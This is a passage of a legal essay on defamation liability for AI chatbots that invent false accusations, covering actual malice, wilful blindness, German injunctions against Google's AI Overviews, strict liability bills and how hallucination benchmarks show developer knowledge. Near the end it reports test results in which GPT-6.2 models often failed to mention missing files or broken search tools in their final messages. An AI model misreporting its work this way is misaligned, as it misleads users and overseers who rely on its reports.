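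Adopting the ordinary meaning would cause another problem, because it requires the risk to be "unjustifiable". To decide whether a risk was justified, a court has to weigh the model's benefits against the harm and consider which precautions were available, much as Hand did in the barge case. Only awareness of the risk would then distinguish recklessness from negligence, and every large developer is aware that its model fabricates. Senators could therefore recover in almost every case where a private person could, which would remove most of the difference between *Sullivan* and *Gertz*. A convincing version of this view has to satisfy the *St. Amant* test as it stands.

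### Doubts about one kind of question

Releasing a model with a known error rate can be reckless if the developer knows where the model's errors are concentrated. In a hypothetical case, a model gives 10 million answers a month, and 2,000 of them contain defamatory fabrications.

| What the user asks | Answers a month | Defamatory fabrications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What crimes a little-known person has committed | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% |
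| Anything else | 9,998,000 | 800 | 0.008% |
| All questions | 10,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.02% |

A developer that knows only the overall rate has little reason to doubt any single answer, since 4,999 out of 5,000 answers contain no defamatory fabrications. But if it also knows the 60% rate, it has reason to doubt every answer about the crimes of little-known people before the model writes it.

The doubt is even stronger for answers that accuse someone. Suppose that 500 of the other 800 answers about crimes accuse nobody and 300 correctly report convictions. The model then makes 1,500 accusations, and 1,200 of them (80%) are false.

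The developer can be compared to a newspaper editor who sets up a box for anonymous accusations and prints them all unread, knowing from experience that six in ten are false. The editor has no thoughts about any particular accusation, but had serious doubts about accusations from that box when deciding to print them all. Under *St. Amant*, obvious reasons to doubt an informant can support a finding of recklessness. It would be odd if the editor could escape that finding by not reading the accusations.

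The result depends on which prompts count as the same kind of question. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* gives several example prompts about a man named Brian Lee. "What crimes has Brian Lee committed?" clearly belongs in the first row of the table. A request for a story about a robbery by Brian Lee does not, because the user knows the result is fiction. A request for facts to support the claim that he committed robbery on a certain night is harder to classify, since the user may believe the claim or may just want a plausible narrative. A developer that counted requests for stories as questions about crimes would find a high rate of invention unrelated to defamation.

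Plaintiffs could also abuse the definition, because once a falsehood is known, a lawyer can always describe a group of questions narrow enough to have a high error rate. A group containing only the question that produced the falsehood has a rate of 100%. Actual malice depends on what the defendant believed, so the people responsible must have recognised the group, and known that its rate was high, before the model gave the answer. A group that an expert first identifies while preparing for trial is at most evidence of what the developer should have known, which goes to negligence.

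No court has said how high the rate must be. *Garrison*'s phrase "awareness of probable falsity" suggests a rate above half. A lower rate might meet the "serious doubts" test, because an editor who knew that three in ten of a source's accusations were false would have good reason to hesitate. A rate of 5% would probably meet neither test, even though it is 250 times the overall rate in the example.

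The bring-home requirement still applies, so the people who approved the release, or who could have stopped the model from answering such questions, must have known about the 60% figure. If it appeared only in a test report that none of them read, the developer would be in much the same position as the *Times*, whose files contained the stories that contradicted the advertisement.

### Why the law treats statistical knowledge differently

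In "Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed" (2012), the law professor Kenneth Simons distinguishes knowing that an act will harm a particular person from knowing that an activity, or a long series of acts, will very probably harm somebody. A driver who speeds through a crossing, knowing that he will almost certainly hit the pedestrian in it, commits a grave wrong. But a company that begins a large construction project, expecting from experience that several workers will suffer serious injuries, is ordinarily not even negligent. Simons defends treating the two cases differently, with qualifications.

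Part of his defence is that if each piece of work is reasonably safe and worth doing, a company that does more of it becomes more certain to injure someone but no more blameworthy. The same reasoning applies to the overall rate in the example. A start-up whose model had the same 0.02% rate but gave only 1,000 answers a month would have about an 18% chance of defaming anyone that month. The larger developer is practically certain to defame someone, but it is no less careful. If such certainty counted as knowledge of falsity, the start-up could be found to have actual malice simply because it had gained customers.

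The argument does not excuse the 60% rate. Each answer is dangerous on its own, so a developer would be taking a serious risk even if its model answered only one such question a year. Similarly, a builder whose workers were hurt in six of every ten attempts at a task could not defend itself by pointing to the size of the project.

Developers could instead rely on not knowing who the victims will be. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law takes a similar position on intentional harm, where it would limit liability based on near-certainty to cases in which the defendant expects to harm a particular person, or someone in a small group within a limited area. The people whom users might ask about are neither a small group nor in one place. But the user's prompt normally contains a name, so there is a particular potential victim by the time the model answers. Although no employee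 sees the name, the developer can decide in advance that the model should not answer such questions without a reliable source, whoever they concern.

Builders and developers also put different people at risk. Construction workers usually know their work is dangerous and are paid for it, whereas someone a chatbot falsely accuses has not agreed to any risk and may never learn of the accusation. This makes the developer less sympathetic than the builder, although it supports compensating the victim as much as blaming the developer.

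Simons's distinction mainly counts against the claim that a developer *knew* its statements were false. But actual malice can also rest on reckless disregard, and someone who doesn't know they will harm a particular person may still be reckless. So for the 60% group, his reasons do little to weaken the plaintiff's best argument.

### Declining to look

A developer that did not know the 60% figure, but suspected a high rate and avoided measuring it, might be wilfully blind. The leading modern account of that doctrine comes from *Global-Tech v. SEB*. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied everything but the cosmetic features of an SEB deep fryer sold overseas, knowing that it would carry no U.S. patent markings. It then asked an attorney to evaluate its product without revealing that it was a copy. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a jury could find from this that Pentalpha believed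 the fryer was probably patented and took deliberate steps to avoid finding out.

Both the belief and the deliberate steps are necessary. Arner (2011) explains that the Court rejected the lower court's looser test, "deliberate indifference to a known risk that a patent exists". That test nearly describes a developer that knows its model fabricates and does nothing about it. Wilful blindness cannot turn aggregate knowledge into instance knowledge, because if the developer knows only that 0.02% of answers are defamatory fabrications, nobody there believes that any given answer is probably false.

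The doctrine could still establish knowledge of an unmeasured error rate for one kind of question. Suppose engineers ask the model a few questions about obscure people's criminal records, and it invents crimes in most of its answers. They propose a full test, but the product's manager cancels it so that the company will have no record of the result. The manager believes the rate is probably high and has acted to avoid confirming it. A court could treat the manager as knowing the rate, and therefore as having serious doubts about each such answer.

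Unless a developer took a deliberate step to avoid the truth, a plaintiff can show only that it failed to investigate. A developer could run thousands of different tests, so omitting one does not show that it was avoiding the result. Releasing answers unread does not show avoidance either, because no company could have people read ten million answers a month. In *Harte-Hanks*, which draws a similar line, the newspaper lost because it deliberately avoided sources that could have settled one doubtful story.

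*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech* cites *Collins v. Waters* (2023), a California case that shows how wilful blindness works in ordinary defamation law. During the 2020 congressional campaign, the defendant said the plaintiff had been dishonourably discharged. He showed her an official document stating otherwise, but she did not verify it and repeated the accusation. The appeals court held that this permitted an inference of wilful blindness, which was evidence of actual malice. However, she had evidence against one specific accusation, while the manager who cancels the test avoids learning about a whole kind of answer, so a court would have to extend the reasoning of *Collins* to apply it to the developer.

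A plaintiff who cannot prove wilful blindness may still be able to prove recklessness, which the U.S. Supreme Court described as less demanding. In the example, the engineers' first few questions might give the manager serious doubts even without the cancelled test.

### Other publishers with predictable errors

OpenAI's comparison with newspapers seems decisive against a rule based on the overall error rate. A news agency that distributes a million items a year, with a defamatory error in one of every 5,000, should expect 200 such errors. Under that rule, the agency would have acted with actual malice in all 200 cases, including those where its reporters checked everything they could.

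The comparison is much weaker against a rule based on a known concentration of errors. The agency would be at risk only if it kept distributing a kind of item that it knew was mostly false, without anyone checking. Breaking news is the harder case, because editors know that early reports of who carried out an attack are often wrong. But editors read each report before publishing it, and they can explain why they believed it or tell readers that it is unconfirmed. Their belief about a particular report can answer the general doubt about such reports. A developer has no such belief about a particular accusation, although it could have software check each one against a source before the user sees the answer.

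### Efforts to reduce the errors

Developers accused of indifference to fabrication point to what they have done about it. After Starbuck sued Google, Al Jazeera's *Conservative activist sues Google over AI-generated statements* (2025) quoted a spokesperson who called hallucinations a well-known issue "which we disclose and work hard to minimise". Starbuck had also sued Meta over its chatbot's false claims, and Fortune reported Meta's reply that it had "already released updates" as part of a continuous effort to improve its models. Cason gave similar efforts considerable weight in *Walters*.

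Such efforts are good evidence against recklessness in the ordinary sense, because a company that works to reduce a risk is not disregarding it. Under *St. Amant*, they are relevant in a narrower way, as evidence of whether the people responsible still had serious doubts about the kind of answer that defamed the plaintiff. Google's spokesperson said that most of Starbuck's claims concerned errors by Bard that the company had worked to address in 2023. The complaint describes false statements that Bard made in 2023, but the 22 outputs Starbuck is suing over date from August to October 2025, after Google had combined Bard with Gemini. Work on Bard in 2023 does not by itself show what Google's staff believed about its models two years later.

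Even with a fairly good filter, the doubt may remain. In the invented example, the model makes 1,200 false accusations and 300 true ones when asked about little-known people's crimes. If a filter removes 70% of the false accusations and none of the true ones, 360 false accusations remain, or 55% of the accusations users see. A filter that removed 90% of the false accusations would leave 120, or 29% of the accusations users see.

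A developer that honestly believed its filter worked would have a strong defence, even if the belief was wrong. The plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the developer had serious doubts, and spending money on a filter suggests that the developer expected it to help. The defence is weaker if the developer tested the filter, saw that most of the accusations that got past it were false, and still let the model answer the questions.

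### Room for error under the First Amendment

The Constitution protects some false statements so that people will not hold back true ones. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2023) highlights *Counterman*'s description of the actual malice rule as "based on fear of 'self-censorship'". A developer that might have to defend every error in court would probably make its model refuse to discuss whole subjects.

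Companies have shown that they are willing to restrict what their models will discuss. In March 2024, Columbia Journalism Review reported that Gemini would not answer questions about elections or political candidates and referred users to Google Search instead, although no libel judgment had required this. If a known error rate were enough to establish actual malice, developers would have reason to apply similar restrictions to anyone who might sue for libel, and users would lose accurate information about powerful people.

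The loss is much smaller if liability depends on a known concentration of errors. In the example, declining all 2,000 questions about the crimes of little-known people would prevent 1,200 false accusations, which are 60% of the model's defamatory fabrications. Out of 10 million answers a month, users would lose 300 accurate reports of convictions and 500 answers that accused nobody. They could not have told the accurate reports from the false accusations without checking elsewhere.

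This narrower rule has a different limitation, because it works best for people who seldom need it. Most people who rarely appear in a model's training text are private. First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Counterman v. Colorado* quotes Justice Amy Coney Barrett's dissent, which says that a private person need satisfy only "an objective standard" to recover actual damages for defamation. Private people would therefore need this theory mainly for presumed or punitive damages. A senator has to prove actual malice even for actual damages, but a model has probably learned enough about senators to be right about them most of the time.

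Minor public figures have the most to gain from this view. Walters was a public figure on gun rights, at least in Cason's view, and Keene is one on certain matters, but neither appears in nearly as much text as a national politician. A company such as Wolf River Electric could be in a similar position if a Minnesota court required it to prove actual malice. For these plaintiffs, the error rate might be high enough to create serious doubts, but they would still have to prove that the people responsible for the product knew the rate.

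This assumes that *Sullivan* remains the law. Justice Clarence Thomas questioned the decision again in his *Counterman* dissent, and if the Court overruled it, states could let public figures recover for negligence. Smolla (2023), analysing *Counterman* in the *Vermont Law Review*, concluded that Thomas's hope of revisiting *Sullivan* was losing momentum.

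## The view that liability should not depend on what the developer knew

If a company replaces a journalist with a language model, there may be nobody left whose knowledge a court can examine. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that rules based on intention could therefore make the use of AI immune from liability. They want courts to judge the care that companies take, regardless of what anyone at the company believed. Under other rules, liability depends only on the model's answer, so a developer that took every precaution must still stop a false and harmful statement or pay for it.

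### Objective standards for AI

Ayres and Balkin, who teach at Yale Law School, describe an AI program as an agent that acts for someone and creates risks but has no intentions of its own. Companies are already liable for much of what their employees do on their behalf. Ayres and Balkin argue that replacing a person with a program should not reduce the care a company owes.

When the law cannot examine a party's state of mind, it can either presume an intention or ignore intention and compare the party's conduct with that of a reasonable person, as negligence law does. Ayres and Balkin would use both approaches for AI. Where a human would be liable only for acting recklessly or knowingly, they would require reasonable care from the people who design, maintain and deploy the program.

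For defamation, proponents of this view would apply a negligence standard. They compare a model that fabricates to a defectively designed product, because it doesn't investigate sources before writing, the way a journalist should. The developer would have to choose training material carefully, filter harmful output, test for risks and keep updating the system. The developer would also have to warn users when the risk of defamation was high, but a warning would not excuse careless design.

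Much of this resembles Volokh's design theory. But Volokh applies his to private plaintiffs, while Ayres and Balkin think it makes no sense to ask whether a language model acted with actual malice. Under their rule, Walters's status as a public figure would not have mattered. He would still have needed evidence that OpenAI left out a reasonable safeguard, and he had no such evidence.

Anyone who would drop the actual malice standard has to answer *Sullivan*, which adopted it so that people would not hold back true statements. Ayres and Balkin reply that such standards protect human liberty, and that current programs have no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened into silence. They also see no reason for readers' right to receive information to produce a different standard for AI, since courts do not excuse a speaker who defames a senator with actual malice just because an audience wanted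 to hear the statement.

This answer is incomplete because a company that fears lawsuits can stop its model from answering, even though nobody can intimidate the model itself. Readers who lose an accurate answer about a senator are equally badly off whether an editor or an engineer removed it. The example of the malicious speaker also leaves out what matters most to readers, the true statements that would disappear along with the false ones. So far, American judges have kept the existing rule. Cason, Adams and Durkin all required plaintiffs whom they treated as public figures to prove actual malice.

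Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, suggest another approach, in which courts weigh several factors to decide when to treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They draw on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in pursuing goals and formed strategies. Their approach seems better suited to an agent carrying out a long task than to a chatbot that invents a lawsuit in a single reply, because that reply may show no sign of a goal that the falsehood served.

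### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich ordered Google to stop making false statements about two related publishers (LG München I, 2026). One runs an online shop called Verlagshaus24, and the other, GeraMond, publishes books and magazines on technology and history.

According to the publishers, a search on January 20 combined the shop's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview began with "yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. It linked the publishers to businesses they had nothing to do with and accused them of trapping customers in subscriptions. A second search six days later produced similar accusations. Both overviews cited a law firm's warning about somebody else, which did not mention the publishers.

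The publishers' lawyers sent Google a warning letter by post and email on February 2. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and directed them to an online form, which they used. A search on February 10 still returned much the same text. On February 24, Google asked for more information. It later displayed different overviews, with a warning not to confuse the shop with the dubious business.

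Google argued that it was acting only as a search engine. In Germany, a search engine usually does not have to act on a page it links to until someone reports an obvious violation. The country's highest civil court adopted this rule because an operator cannot check the whole web, and people could hardly use the internet without search.

The Munich judges held that an overview is different. Google's system had evaluated the pages it found and written an answer in its own words, with its own headings and advice to readers. Above all, none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the businesses in question, so the accusation was Google's own statement. Google could have checked the accusation against those pages without contacting anyone. No website had made the accusation, so the publishers had nobody else to sue.

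Google also argued that readers can follow the links and know not to trust AI output blindly. Cason had accepted a similar argument in *Walters*, but LG München I rejected it. The judges reasoned that a speaker does not escape liability just because further research would expose the falsehood. German courts already apply this principle to newspaper headlines, since some people read only the front page. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be wrong. The judges added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

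That last point is persuasive against any company that sells its product as a way to avoid reading the sources. It is less clear how the court would have ruled if the overview had contained a prominent warning next to the accusation.

Two other parts of the reasoning would be hard to reproduce in the United States. The judges gave little weight to Google's freedom of expression, because an AI-generated opinion comes from an algorithm and does not express anyone's conviction. They also required Google to show that the most damaging factual claims were true, whereas an American plaintiff generally has to prove that they are false.

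The judges refused to prohibit one of the statements, a claim that the publishers worked with a particular debt collector, because it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google and the publishers had not shown it was false. Google must pay 80% of the court costs and risks a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order.

The order is interim, and Google announced on June 12 that it would appeal, as Reuters' *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable* (2026) reports. A spokesperson said that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors", as quoted in MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims*. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) reports that a Berlin court has also considered when a company must treat an AI Overview as its own statement, in a case with different facts.

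### What German law grants without fault

The injunction rests on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which lets a person demand that whoever caused an unlawful interference stop it. The claimant does not have to prove fault, so it did not matter whether anyone at Google had known or should have known that the accusation was false.

Unlike an injunction, damages under section 823 of the Code require intent or negligence, so a publisher seeking compensation for lost sales would have to show that Google was at least careless. The court would then have to consider which errors Google could foresee and which safeguards it could have used, much as an American court would in a negligence case. The Munich publishers asked only for an injunction, and the judges did not reach these questions.

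Notice may still matter even for the injunction. LG München I left open whether Google has to check an overview only after someone reports a problem, because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. The result is therefore compatible with Volokh's view that a developer's responsibility begins with a report, although the court refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations and denied it the notice-and-takedown protection that ordinary search engines have.

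A court in Aachen followed the Munich ruling on September 24, 2026, and relied more openly on notice. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, explains that Google's AI Mode, a search feature that writes full answers, had confused a doctor with another former professor and falsely attributed to him a suspension from work, a criminal conviction and several employment disputes. He complained on August 28, the day a colleague told him about it, but Google declined to act, and a lawyer's letter on September 15 did not help.

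The Aachen judges thought Google could easily have checked the complaint by presenting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have recognised the mistake. But a model's retraction is weak evidence, as it was when Volokh questioned GPT-4. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich judges proposed, is more reliable. Even so, the doctor obtained his order less than four weeks after he learned of the falsehood, while Starbuck, who first complained to Google in 2023, is still in court.

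Like Volokh's rule, an injunction does not help people who never discover the falsehood, and it cannot undo harm already done. Pfitzer advises people to save screenshots with the search terms, date and time, because answers change between searches and it is often impossible to prove later what an answer contained.

This variability also weakened Google's defence in Munich. Google pointed out that the accusations no longer appeared, but the judges held that there was still a risk of repetition. Google had not signed a binding promise to stop, and it could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the same statements again.

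If the statements reappear, knowledge becomes relevant again, because a German court can fine a company for breaching an injunction only if the company was at fault. Google now knows which statements it must not repeat, so the dispute would be over whether it had done enough to block them.

American courts could not simply adopt this remedy, because the First Amendment makes them very reluctant to prohibit speech before a trial has established that it is false.

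### Strict liability for defective products

Strict product liability would go further than the German injunction by making the developer pay damages even if it had been careful. The main argument for it is that some harm remains after a developer has taken reasonable precautions, such as the $1.44 million a year left after the $2 million filter in the earlier invented example. It seems fairer for the developer than the victims to bear that loss, because the developer earns money from the model and the victims never agreed to the risk.

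The developer would still have a reason to install the filter:

Cost without the filter: $4.8 million a year in damages

Cost with the filter: $2 million + $1.44 million = $3.44 million a year

Victims would also not have to persuade a jury that a reasonable developer would have used this particular filter.

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed a form of strict liability in the U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025). Their bill would treat AI systems as products and allow claims for careless design, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. It would also make a developer liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the developer had "exercised all possible care". The harms it covers include reputational injury. Durbin argues in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, published by Senator Hawley's office, that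 the threat of lawsuits will force companies to develop their products with safety in mind.

The bill counts a product's unexpected behaviours as part of its design, so a developer could hardly argue that fabrication was not part of the design because nobody had intended it. But in a claim about warnings, the claimant would still have to prove that the developer knew of the risk, or should have foreseen it, when the product left the developer's control. A measured fabrication rate would be useful evidence of that.

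The bill does not specify when false answers make a model defective. If one false accusation is enough, the developer in effect insures everyone its model defames. If a claimant has to show that the model as a whole is unreasonably dangerous, the court will probably apply something like the risk-utility test, which is close to negligence.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers defamation. It lists reputational injury, but one of its findings describes the proposed rules as not "implicating expressive speech", and a developer would probably cite that finding in its defence. Even if the bill does cover defamation, *Gertz* would rule out liability without fault on matters of public concern, and Congress cannot avoid a constitutional limit by calling speech a product. The bill also names individuals and attorneys general, but not companies, as those who can sue, so Wolf River Electric might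 not be able to use it.

The senators introduced the bill on September 29, 2025. It was referred to the Senate Judiciary Committee that day, and BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists no later action. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* says it is unclear whether the White House would support this kind of liability, given its policy of minimising burdens on AI developers.

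The European Union has extended strict liability to software, but not for defamation. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers AI systems placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Individuals, but not companies, can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of personal data files. They cannot claim for reputational harm or purely financial loss, so a defamed person would have to rely on national law, such as the German rules on injunctions and damages.

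Someone injured by a chatbot's false medical advice has a better chance of succeeding under the directive, but according to its introductory text, information is not a product. So the claimant would probably have to show that the software was defective, not just that the advice was wrong.

### True answers lost to caution

Liability without fault may lead developers to suppress true statements along with false ones. After the Munich ruling, *A German Court Made Google Liable For What Its AI Says About You* (Manic, 2026) predicted that AI search systems would become cautious and stop naming businesses that are hard to identify. There is little evidence yet that this has happened. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI search impossible, but the judges found that it had offered no support for this claim.

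Strict liability does create this incentive, though, at least where the developer has to pay damages. In the earlier example, the developer could leave out the filter under Hand's formula if the filter also cost users $3 million in lost true answers. Under strict liability, the developer would install the filter because it would spend $2 million and save $3.36 million in damages. It would consider the users' $3 million loss only to the extent that disappointed users stopped paying or went elsewhere.

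An injunction carries less of this risk because it covers only the statements the claimant has challenged. A developer can comply by blocking those statements and leaving its model's other answers alone. This is a good reason to follow German law, under which a person can have a falsehood stopped without proving fault but must prove fault to recover damages. What the developer knew, or should have learned from testing its model, would then matter mainly to whether it owes damages.

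## Whether evaluation results give a developer knowledge

A plaintiff seeking damages usually has to show what the developer knew or should have known, and the developer's own tests are likely to be the best evidence. Before releasing a model, developers run evaluations, structured tests that can measure how often its factual claims are false. They publish some of the results in system cards. Each result shows only that one version of the model, under certain settings, gave false answers to some share of a fixed set of questions. How much this reveals about a defamatory answer depends on the questions and how the testers counted errors.

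### How the tests count errors

OpenAI's SimpleQA, one of the best-known tests, uses short questions that each have a single indisputable answer. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, chose questions that were difficult for GPT-4. A grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The ideal model answers as many questions correctly as it can and declines the rest. *HalluLens* (2025), another benchmark, reports that SimpleQA has 4,326 questions and that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models of 2024, each answered fewer than 40% correctly. Models often gave a wrong answer when they should have declined.

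PersonQA, another OpenAI test, is more relevant to defamation because it tests models on publicly available facts about people. In April 2025, OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini reported PersonQA hallucination rates of 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI explained that o3 made more claims overall, and therefore more correct claims as well as more false ones. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, and these figures don't show how often current models hallucinate.

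How often o4-mini's answers were false depends on whether its 48% hallucination rate on PersonQA is a share of all questions or only of those it attempted. The card gave the model's accuracy as 36%. If the 48% is also a share of all questions, the model declined the remaining 16%, and 57% of the answers it gave (48 of every 84) were false. But the card described PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers. If the 48% is a share of those, slightly fewer than half were false. The difference could matter under *Garrison*, which requires awareness of probable falsity, because o4-mini's answers about people were, as a group, probably false only on the first reading.

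Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, defines the hallucination rate differently in its AA-Omniscience test. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly, so it measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know. According to Aigazine, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of about 50% and a hallucination rate of about 89%. Out of 100 questions, it therefore answered about 50 correctly and 44 or 45 wrongly, and declined the rest. About 47% of the answers it gave were false, so a lawyer who told a jury that the model was wrong 89% of the time would be misreading the result.

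### Recent results

The same caution applies to the newest models. 凤凰网's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), a Chinese article on GPT-6.2's November launch, gives AA-Omniscience hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the smaller Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen had rates of 11% and 8%. Suppose Astra and Carbon each answered 60 of 100 questions correctly. Astra would get about 24 of the other 40 wrong, so 28% of its answers would be false. Carbon would get about four wrong, or 7% of its answers.

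That difference could matter in a negligence case, because a competitor's model that declines when it doesn't know is a good example of a safer design. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-6 Astra, is another, because it had a rate of 50% and guessed less often than GPT-6.2. OpenAI could answer that GPT-6.2 is better in other respects, and a court would have to weigh those benefits against the additional errors.

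Anthropic's results also depend on how often a model declines to answer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on a multilingual test of factual knowledge the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and answered "unsure" on 55.2%. If the rest were correct, 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. A second test used questions with false premises, and the model handled 80.0% of them honestly, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. This second test is closer to defamation cases, since "What was Smith convicted of?" has a false premise if Smith has no convictions.

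OpenAI has also tested models on prompts that resemble ordinary use. For GPT-5.2, Aigazine reports that 0.8% of individual claims were incorrect, but 5.8% of responses contained at least one major error. The second figure can be higher because one response may contain many claims. A developer that knows only the rate per claim could easily underestimate how many users receive something false.

More recently, OpenAI has concentrated on known failures. For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), OpenAI took conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged factual errors and ran them through the new model. It measured how often the new response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged one. Astra did substantially better on the first measure than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat a flagged error. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6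 Astra System Card* (October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, lists the same test as its only one for hallucinations.

GPT-6.2 did worse than GPT-6 in two of OpenAI's tests of how honestly a model reports on its own work. In one, something such as a missing file prevents the model from doing its task properly. 凤凰网 reports that the share of cases in which Astra failed to mention the obstacle rose from 11.09% to 22.28%, while Sol's figure was 24.08%. In the other, the task requires a search but the search tool is broken. The share of final messages that didn't acknowledge this rose from 7.58% to 23.00% when the testers used the model through OpenAI's API.

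The broken-search test resembles Walters's case, in which ChatGPT could not open the document it summarised. Unlike Walters, a plaintiff today could cite a measured rate for such failures. That rate still would not prove that an answer was probably false, because the model admitted the problem in 77% of cases and may have answered correctly from memory in some of the others. The result would be more useful in a negligence case, as evidence that OpenAI knew of a specific failure and could have built a check for it.

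### How close each result comes to instance knowledge

The table starts with the kind of result that is furthest from instance knowledge and ends with the closest.

| Result | What the developer learns | Under negligence | Under actual malice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rate | Some answers will be false | The harm was foreseeable | Very little |
| Rate for a type of question | Answers of this type are often false | A targeted safeguard was needed | Serious doubts, if the rate was high |
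| Confidence signal | This answer is probably wrong | An available warning went unused | Serious doubts, if people chose to show such answers |
| Red-team transcript naming a real person | The model made this false statement in testing | The harm to this person was foreseeable | Knowledge of falsity, if the model repeats the statement |
| Confirmed user complaint | The released product made this false statement | Failing to act was probably careless | Knowledge of falsity, if the product repeats the statement |

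In the last column, the plaintiff also has to prove that the people responsible for the publication knew of the result.

An overall rate is one of the numbers a court needs to weigh a precaution under Hand's formula, but it gives little reason to doubt any one answer. A rate for one type of question can give such a reason, as in the earlier example of accusations against little-known people. Companies already divide their results this way for some subjects. According to *Public evidence library*, a catalogue of company claims, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on high-stakes prompts about medicine, law and finance. The developer knows the rate itself, but the public can't work it out from this comparison alone, since a fall from 40% to 19% and a fall from 0.4% to 0.19% are both reductions of 52.5%.

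A confidence signal estimates, while the model answers, how likely the answer is to be right. A developer can derive one from the probabilities the model assigns to its words, ask the model how sure it is, or generate several answers and see whether they agree. The last method would have caught the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai. Wei and colleagues found that models overstated their confidence when asked, but that the more often a model gave the same answer over 100 attempts, the more likely that answer was to be correct.

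Unlike the other results in the table, the signal concerns the disputed answer itself and exists when the user receives that answer. It could therefore identify a doubtful accusation that nobody has reported. But it gives only a probability, and usually no person sees it. A low score that the program calculates and then discards is much like the news stories in the *Times*'s files that nobody consulted.

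Someone has to decide what the program does with a low score. Suppose testing shows that four out of five accusations are false when the score is below 20%, and a manager decides to display them anyway because users dislike refusals. The manager has serious doubts about each of those accusations before the model writes it. The decision would be some of the strongest evidence of reckless disregard that an evaluation could produce, although the manager might reply that a warning beside each answer expressed the doubt. A developer that never calculates a score is in a better position on actual malice, but a plaintiff could argue that omitting it was negligent. Calculating the score takes more computing power because the model has to generate several answers to each question, so the negligence argument is strongest if the developer needs to do this only for answers that accuse someone.

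In red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. If a tester asks about a real senator, the model invents a criminal charge, and the tester establishes that the charge is false, somebody working for the developer has instance knowledge before release. The evidence of instance knowledge is weaker if the tester never checked the charge, or was looking only for a general tendency and recorded "invents crimes" without the senator's name. If the tester used a made-up name, the developer would know how the model responds to a type of question but not what it outputs about any real person.

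A user complaint that an employee has confirmed is stronger evidence of developer knowledge than a red-team transcript, because it shows that the falsehood reached someone outside the company. If no one at the company has read the complaint, it ranks below a transcript that a tester has checked.

OpenAI's test on flagged conversations turns users' complaints about factual errors into an evaluation. If a user had reported that an old model invented a fraud conviction for a real person, and the test showed the new model repeating it, OpenAI would have a record of a specific falsehood in a product it was about to release. The test would also preserve the complaint across model versions, which helps a plaintiff when the employees who first read it have left. However, OpenAI describes the conversations as de-identified. If de-identification removed the accused person's name, the record would show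 that the new model still invents convictions but not that it still defames that person. The flags could also concern any kind of factual error, and probably most of them don't involve anyone's reputation.

### Whether a test result describes the product

A plaintiff who relies on a test result has to connect it to the product people use, but test questions often differ from the ones users ask. SimpleQA's questions are deliberately hard, so its error rates are probably higher than those in ordinary use. Cases that users have flagged are even less typical. OpenAI expects error rates on them to be "much higher than the true error rates in production" and warns against treating those rates as estimates of everyday performance.

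For defamation, however, SimpleQA may miss the most dangerous errors. Every question in it has an answer, whereas chatbots defame people mainly by making up an answer when there is nothing to report. Asking which university a scientist attended does not test whether a model will invent an embezzlement suit against a radio host. PersonQA has a similar limitation if its publicly available facts are mostly about well-known people. A low error rate on either test would be weak evidence that a model is safe to ask about a private person's criminal record.

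Evaluation results can also depend on the length of the answer. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) compared models' answers to five short questions asked separately with their answers to one long query that combined all five, and found systematic mismatches. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that gets a fact right in a one-line test will get it right in a biography, which is where Starbuck's acquaintance encountered the assault accusations.

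Live search changes the results again. A model that knows nothing about an obscure person may do much better once it can find a reliable page, so an error rate measured without search could greatly overstate the errors in a product with search. But Wolf River's complaint describes a search system that cited real pages to support a claim about a lawsuit that did not exist. Only a test of the whole product, including its search tool, would show which effect is stronger.

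The same is true of system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer adds before the user's words. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for deception without the standard instructions it uses in its own products, which are partly meant to prevent such behaviour. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced how often the newer models failed to mention obstacles. The published rates therefore describe the underlying model better than Codex. They may be quite accurate for a product that another company builds on the model with its own instructions.

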